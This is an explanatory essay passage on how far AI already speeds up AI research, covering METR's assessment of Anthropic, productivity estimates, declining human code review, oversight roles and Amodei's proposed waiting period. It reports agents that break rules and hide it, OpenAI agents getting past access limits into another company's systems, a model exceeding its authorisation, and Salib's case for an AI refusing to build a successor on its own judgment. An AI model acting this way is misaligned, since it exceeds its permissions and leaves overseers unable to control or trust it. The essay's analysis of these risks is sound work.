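
They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, as much as doubling training compute. With r at 1, a gain of 4.5 points must double the research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

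Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, a little over half of what the loop would need to keep speeding up its own progress.

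Even that is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 percent per point. Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up research by the same factor when the work needs compute. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong.

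Other errors could make self-sustaining acceleration more likely than the estimate suggests. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If nearly all of a fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing, and say their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

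The estimate is a reasonable first attempt, but modest changes in the inputs could reverse the answer. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill made a similar point about an earlier version of the paper in a July note for METR (2026), where they both work. They called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. If each software improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, as 9 percent per point implies, the total is 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² and so on, or about 2.3. As long as staff and compute keep growing at a steady rate, software would therefore eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. The recent doubling in the pace of progress that METR reported at Anthropic is thus compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

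Forecasters have given fairly low odds of a large acceleration. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines software efficiency with training compute, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put the chance at 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance of a different event, that AI could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Such complete automation would lead to an explosion only if the returns to research were high enough.

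Smith doubts that the distinction matters much, because AI is improving so quickly that he expects it to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway. This helps the inevitability argument, which can survive without premise 5 if ordinary progress is fast enough. But Smith also thinks that pacing might let safety research catch up if progress is steady, but would only postpone the danger by a few years if there is an explosion. By his own reasoning, then, the value of r matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to slow AI development.

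## How much of AI development does AI already do?

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders have trouble finding this out, because most of the research happens inside a few companies that keep their methods secret and use some models for months before releasing them.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

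According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length in thezvi, METR's access included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, code output, surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

### A doubled pace of improvement

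METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The estimate compares rates of progress, so it doesn't mean that the models are twice as capable.

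The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of calculation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement is about 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

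The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. But METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison exaggerates the change, because a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration.

The index also favours well-defined tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. METR gives reasons to suspect that it may understate progress too. Some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

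Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for the Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that were not yet public. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at its old pace, which someone could still argue from public models alone. But outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

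METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

AI progress can also speed up because people have a good idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. METR's 80 percent figure is about what kept the pace high a year later.

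Even if the guess is right, AI was not doing 80 percent of the research. AI can double a laboratory's pace by assisting researchers, without completing any project alone. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

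METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This bears on the argument that compute shortages will hold back automated research. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it is not confident in its current assessment.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

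METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

Because of the redactions, readers can't see why METR thinks AI is the main reason for the continuing acceleration or how it analysed the bottlenecks, though they can see roughly how it arrived at 1.9. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

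McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. In a capability race, a developer that wants to warn people about an acceleration may be unable to prove it without helping its rivals accelerate too.

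Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to sell shares to the public. Fast progress would appeal to investors, though uncontrolled progress might not. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies it works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this statement was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version.

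The factor of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI research automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can reliably tell 1.97 from 2, and a developer will usually be able to argue that it is still just below the threshold.

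### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's progress might only have doubled.

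The reason is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl applied to machines that divide a job among several processors. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI speeds up 52 days of that work by a factor of 12. Those 52 days shrink to a little over four. The other 48, perhaps spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, don't change. The project now takes about 52 days, so it goes 1.9 times as fast.

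This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the 52 percent, which is the share that produces METR's 1.9. The two figures also measure different things, since one is people's opinion of their own productivity and the other is the growth of a test score. The same formula gives the other values in this table.

| Speed-up on the work that AI helps with | Overall speed-up if AI helps with 52% of the work | Overall speed-up if AI helps with 80% of the work |
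|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 12 times | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
| 24 times | 2.0 times | 4.3 times |
| Instant | 2.1 times | 5.0 times |

If AI helps with 52 percent of the work, a rise from 6 to 12 in the staff polls barely changes the overall pace. Having AI help with 80 percent of the work would nearly double that pace.

Staff can also become much more productive at tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR, which surveyed 349 technical workers earlier in the year, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to make an interactive data dashboard. This is much faster than building it by hand, but the gain in value may be small because the researcher might never have built it without AI.

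### Why the staff reports might be roughly right

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the reported twelvefold gain more seriously. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the doubled pace and works out how much faster researchers would have to be to produce it:

1. Capabilities grow because developers use more compute and because they improve their software. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
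2. Improving software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments gets no extra boost, labour has to be sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it might have to be about tenfold.

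Cotra finds the agreement between ten and 12 surprisingly good, but it is between a rough model and a poll that METR considers very weak. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure when it includes other developers, the first two steps would give a speed-up in labour of about three times.

Cotra's model and Amdahl's law can both explain how a twelvefold gain in labour might double the pace, but they predict very different results from further gains. If the gain in labour doubles from 12 to 24, the whole project in the 52 percent example goes only about 4 percent faster. In Cotra's model, software progress goes about 40 percent faster, because labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within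 a year. That extrapolation is valid only if something like her second step remains true at speeds no laboratory has reached.

### Code, surveys and a failed experiment

AI's contribution to code is easier to measure than its contribution to ideas. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that in the second quarter of that year its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared software as in 2024. It also said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added in May. Alphabet has said that AI writes 50 percent of new code at Google. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

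Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the extra code is as good, line for line, as earlier code, then coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since people who can get code with almost no effort will probably ask for code that they need less.

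Other estimates from the first half of 2026 are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of the year and 1.6 some months later.

Anthropic's staff surveys have drawn criticism. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". METR still agreed that the model in question posed very little risk of automating research, but mostly because of other evidence. After Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for basic information, such as what the question was and how long people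 spent answering it.

An experiment could avoid these problems by giving AI tools to some developers, or for some tasks, and not for others. METR did this in early 2025 and found that the tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attempt with newer tools, which began in August 2025. Many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefited most from the tools were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would have understated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

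The developers' refusal is modest evidence that the tools had become useful, but it also made the best method for measuring the tools' effect unreliable just as that effect became more important.

### The companies' own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the index doesn't conflict with METR's finding that AI mainly assists. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overestimate how much of a project another Claude led, or misidentify who made the important decisions.

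The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such trends often slow because companies automate the easiest work first. An index that weights all tasks equally could also reach 90 percent while people still made the few most important decisions.

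On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its internal measurements showed it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system that needs this much help can still be very useful, but the supervisors' time limits how many such systems a laboratory can use.

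OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress". According to a podcast summary that Noah Smith reproduced in September, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called AI that can do AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

### Agents with a research question of their own

Kirgis and colleagues tested a harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

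Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Anthropic has since released better models and privately uses still better ones. Even so, the outcome fits what Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn. Agents could write the code and run the experiments, but the results did not satisfy the people who knew the question best.

If the main weakness of automated research is poor judgment about which results are worth having, it could improve quickly once models learn to judge this better. But training a model to choose a good question is harder than training it to write code that passes a test, because it may take years to find out whether the question was good.

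### Naam's objections after METR's report

Naam published his sceptical essay in late September, before METR's assessment appeared. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he disputes that this will become a runaway explosion.

METR's assessment is the most direct evidence against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration. Naam had only public information, while the newest models in METR's data were still secret. Anthropic's progress probably sped up, but it is less clear that the whole field's did, since the estimate is only 1.4 with other developers included. Others had also expected less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

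Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. METR found that Anthropic sped up without increasing its training compute faster than before, which weakens the first point but doesn't refute the second. Cotra, who is much more alarmed than Naam, makes nearly the same point when she says that AI's help must keep growing to sustain the new pace. METR reported that it saw no strongly diminishing returns, but readers can't examine its evidence.

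Naam's argument that real research is harder than benchmarks still holds almost entirely. METR acknowledged that it measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the agents' failure to reproduce two papers to their authors' satisfaction supports his argument.

METR's figures also don't refute Naam's main claim that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself, because even a weak loop can double the pace. Without faster growth in staff or compute, Anthropic's pace should level off if Naam is right and keep rising if the loop is sustaining itself.

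Naam reads OpenAI's data as further evidence of a weak loop, because he sees little improvement in its models on real research tasks. METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't cover OpenAI's models. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data. Altman has promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to OpenAI that Amodei promised to Anthropic, so METR or a similar group may be able to compare the two companies.

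## Would automated AI research leave humans in charge of it?

METR found that AI at Anthropic still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so the last premise of the inevitability argument, that people lose their part in AI research, is still a prediction. Developers often respond to it by promising to keep a human "in the loop", a phrase that covers at least five roles:

- Doing the work, which means writing code and running experiments.
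- Choosing its direction, by deciding which questions deserve time and compute.
- Approving results before anyone builds on them.
- Understanding the results well enough to explain and question them.
- Being able to stop the work.

### One research project at three stages of automation

A hypothetical laboratory wants its models to invent fewer facts. At first, four researchers fill all five roles, and they spend three months on the problem. They suspect that the training data contains too many confident guesses, so they write a filter and run 20 experiments to test it.

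Two years later, the team studies the same question with AI agents, which write the code and run 400 experiments in a week. The researchers read the ten most promising results, argue about them and ask the agents to rerun one experiment. The researchers wrote none of the code, but they chose the question and understand the answer reasonably well.

In the third version, the agents spend a weekend looking through the model's mistakes and decide for themselves to work on the problem of invented facts. They run 4,000 experiments and send the head of research a two-page summary that recommends a change to the training method. She has 40 such summaries to review on Monday, so even if she spends her whole eight-hour day on them, each gets 12 minutes. She approves all 40. Neither she nor anyone else in the building could explain why the change works, but she can still cut off the agents' compute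 with one phone call.

By this stage people no longer do the work but can still halt it. Approval has become a formality, because the head of research would have approved a flawed summary too. Her power to stop the agents is also limited in practice, because she would need a reason to use it and nearly everything she knows about the project comes from the agents.

Real laboratories seem to be between the second version and the third. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task when Claude does most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. It also cites a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny put the company on the third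 of his steps of AI adoption and said it was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception".

### Whoever checks less moves faster

As AI agents get better at research, careful checking slows a laboratory more relative to a less careful rival. Suppose two laboratories have agents that take five days to find an improvement. One checks each improvement for five days and the other for one, so their cycles last ten days and six, and the less careful laboratory is about 1.7 times as fast. If better agents find each improvement in one day and the checks take as long as before, the cycles last six days and two, and the less careful laboratory is three times as fast.

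Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect human oversight of AI research to decline, partly because of this kind of pressure. Their report, *When AI Builds AI*, is about a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They accept that researchers could in principle supervise AI's contributions closely, but think automated research would give people less time for review and less material they can read. One participant, who worked for a frontier developer, had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Spending half an hour checking each one would have taken him about three months.

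In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, describes how the checks might disappear. In his story, people check an AI's output carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They give the system vaguer goals, and later access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

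This could happen even at a careful company. If one recommendation in a thousand hides a serious flaw and the company approves 40 a week, a serious flaw will appear once every 25 weeks on average. The people checking for these flaws will find nothing in most weeks, which gives a manager looking for savings a reason to reduce the checking.

Hendrycks presents this as an example of natural selection, which he thinks applies to anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads more or less widely because of them. Companies adapt AI systems in different ways, copy the designs that work, and use some far more than others. He expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that gain influence at people's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will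 tend to get better results. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, also calls it selfish for an AI to help people build a more intelligent AI that they understand less.

The comparison with evolution is useful but incomplete, because people choose which AI systems to copy, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and competition should favour obedient AI agents too, because businesses want agents that follow instructions. But people can only select for what they can observe. An agent that breaks rules and hides it will look as obedient as one that never breaks them, and it may get more done.

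### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the argument from competition to the whole of society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. They consider the second reason easier to overlook. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to represent its citizens.

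Humans could lose control without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI make the decisions. Companies and workers would also invest less in human skills that they expect AI to replace, so fewer people would be able to take the work back. People might try to use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the state.

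Kulveit and colleagues focus on the economy, culture and states, but they mention that a similar argument might apply to research. AI companies currently need their researchers. When more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown, their letter carried weight partly because the signers could quit and would be hard to replace. If AI agents could do their jobs, a threat to resign would hardly matter.

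*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism, since people keep their bargaining power if AI stops improving before it can replace them. Toner and colleagues found no consensus among workshop participants about whether it will. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. But human approval can become a formality well before AI can do everything, once agents produce more than people can read.

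### What happened to code review at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before the company merges them. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

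The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
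|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds because there were so many more pull requests, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

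However, the usual signs of bad code did not get worse. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company merged as essentially flat, although by one count it slipped from 91 to 85 percent. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although their number rose because there were so many more pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

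Much of the human review may never have caught anything important, or the AI reviewers may have caught important problems just as well. If so, the company gave up very little. But the damage may also take longer to appear. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the merge rate means less once review is more lenient. They read the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

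Both explanations fit the argument from competition. A manager at this company could see that output had doubled and that the share of it being reverted had not risen, and would have had no obvious reason to bring back human review. Hendrycks expects people to drop their checks in that situation. But a mistake in customer-service software can usually be reversed, and a company that trains frontier models may have more reason to be careful.

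Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got these changes approved with less scrutiny than core members did, whereas core members got less scrutiny for changes written by people alone. AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem of reviewing so much code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that teams using them still had trouble keeping up. Its interviews suggest that teams turned to AI review because they already had too much to read.

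### Approval without understanding

Frontier developers publish little about their own code review, but some of their staff have described it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of models' work. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are a few people's remarks, and others at the same companies may read every line. But both people seem to have been doing their jobs normally, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the problem.

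Using AI may also make people less able to understand the work when they do look at it. In randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors. On average, they were not significantly faster. A laboratory that plans for its researchers to step in when something goes wrong needs them to keep these skills.

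Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to stop approval from becoming a formality. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Together, those people would have to show that they thoroughly understood the design and what the code does, and that they knew the findings well. They would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. If they failed, work on that part of the research would stop until they could pass, and repeated failures would block releases.

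In the imagined laboratory, the head of research would fail on most of her 40 summaries. The proposal is appealing because it tests understanding directly, and auditors could keep the cost down by examining only a sample of the work. But if only one laboratory adopted strict audits, its researchers would have to slow down enough to follow the agents, while researchers at rival laboratories would not.

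### Why a developer might keep people in charge anyway

In the example of the two laboratories, unchecked improvements were as good as checked ones. If they aren't, a developer that skips the checks will hurt itself. The faster laboratory saves four days per cycle. If a flaw that proper checks would have caught takes 60 days of retraining to fix, checking saves time overall when it catches such a flaw more often than once in 15 cycles. OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra when the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation, and an unreliable AI researcher would be a greater liability, because its mistakes could end up in every later model.

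This is a strong reason to expect careful checks while agents often make mistakes, but it weakens as they improve. If checks caught a major flaw only once in 100 cycles, the laboratory would spend 400 days on checks to save 60. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone other than the developer. A developer can respond only to flaws it notices, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that some flaws in a trained model may not be detectable.

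People also control the money, chips and electricity. Toner and colleagues list raising funds, buying or renting hardware and keeping it running among the functions that AI development needs besides experiments and training. Boards and investors make these decisions slowly, and the sums are large enough that they ask questions. OpenAI used this kind of control when it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026. As long as people own the data centres and can switch them off, they will probably keep the last of the five roles.

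But controlling the resources gives people only coarse control over the research. A factory owner who can cut off the power decides whether the factory runs, but may know nothing about what it makes. Switching the agents off also becomes more disruptive as a company relies on them more, because all of its research stops with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI make investment decisions too, if it makes them better than people do. People would then still approve the chip purchases, but perhaps with as little understanding as the head of research had when she approved her 40 summaries.

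The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They also think people tend to overlook ways of controlling AI other than approving its every action or trusting its values. Engineers already control machines that are much too fast to supervise step by step. They limit what a machine can reach, monitor it, and build in automatic shut-off switches. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control, and markets and regulators to punish companies that do it badly.

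They are right that a person can be in charge without reading everything. A bank doesn't need a clerk to inspect every card payment. In the third version of the imagined project, a laboratory could keep real control, much more than 40 hurried signatures would give it, by limiting the agents' access, testing each new training method independently, and having people investigate a random sample of the results.

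Narayanan and Kapoor's view probably fits hospitals and banks better than AI laboratories. A hospital buys its AI from someone else, answers to regulators and adopts new tools slowly. A frontier developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, before any customer or regulator has seen it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also got past the kind of technical limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. People noticed the break-in and tightened the limits, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but only after the agents had reached another company's systems.

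### Would an AI want a successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI would have the same reason as people to worry about building a more capable AI. The new AI might not share its builder's goals, and the builder might be unable to control it. If a system that wants above all to cure diseases trains a more powerful successor, and the successor turns out to want something else, the first system's goal may lose out for good. Unless it knows how to give a successor its own goals, an AI might prefer not to build one.

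The argument also applies to a system that improves itself. If the system changes so much that it acquires new goals, then judged by its old goals, it has been replaced.

This is a clever argument against the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent machine will start improving itself. But it applies only to an AI that has lasting goals of its own, understands the risk, and can refuse. Today's agents help to train their successors because people tell them to, and if a model refused, its developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault and retrain it. The AI might also solve the problem of passing on its goals before people do, and then it would lose its reason to hold back. And AIs at rival companies could be in much the same position as their developers, each expecting another to build a successor if it doesn't.

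Salib's argument also offers limited comfort to anyone who wants people to be in charge. If an AI declined to build a dangerous successor, the outcome might be very good, but the AI would have made the decision.

### The waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a limit on how soon a model may work on its successors. He thinks recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At one end, developers have used AI for years to write code for filtering data, which he considers unremarkable. He believes full recursive self-improvement, at the other end, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He wants a principled way to draw a line between the two.

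He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He would like a law to require this, with an agency able to make the period much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

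In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculates how much time this might gain. He supposes that AI goes through six more generations before people can no longer stop it. The second column of the table extends his calculation to the longer waits. The third shows the largest number of generations that could fit into a year if each had to wait for help from the previous one and training took no time.

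| Waiting period | Delay over six generations | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 4 |

So Anthropic's version gains less than three months, while the proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months. These figures are probably too high. They would hold only if research stopped during each wait, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as good. Häggström acknowledges that he is being generous and thinks six generations may be far too many.

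The third column shows that a waiting period, unlike a single delay, could set a minimum gap between generations. An intelligence explosion needs each generation to arrive sooner than the last, so this would limit how fast one could go. If a new model comes out every four months, a 14-day wait leaves it free to work on its successors for 88 percent of that time. If models came out every three weeks, the same wait would take up two thirds of the time. The rule would therefore hardly affect the present pace but would matter more if progress sped up sharply. Even so, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, far more than anyone could follow, so it is much too short to keep people in charge. A limit of four to six generations a year might give them a chance.

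A waiting period also doesn't require researchers to test and understand a new model before it starts work on the next one. It gives them time to do so, but it ends on schedule whether or not they have.

The exemption for safety work makes sense because the point of waiting is to let safety research catch up, and a better model can help with that. But it is hard to say where safety work ends. A method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and better at AI research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The developer compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his own programming agents, one of which twice ignored a rule he had put in capital letters. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could perhaps check whether the company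 keeps to the exemption, if they can see what its staff use each model for.

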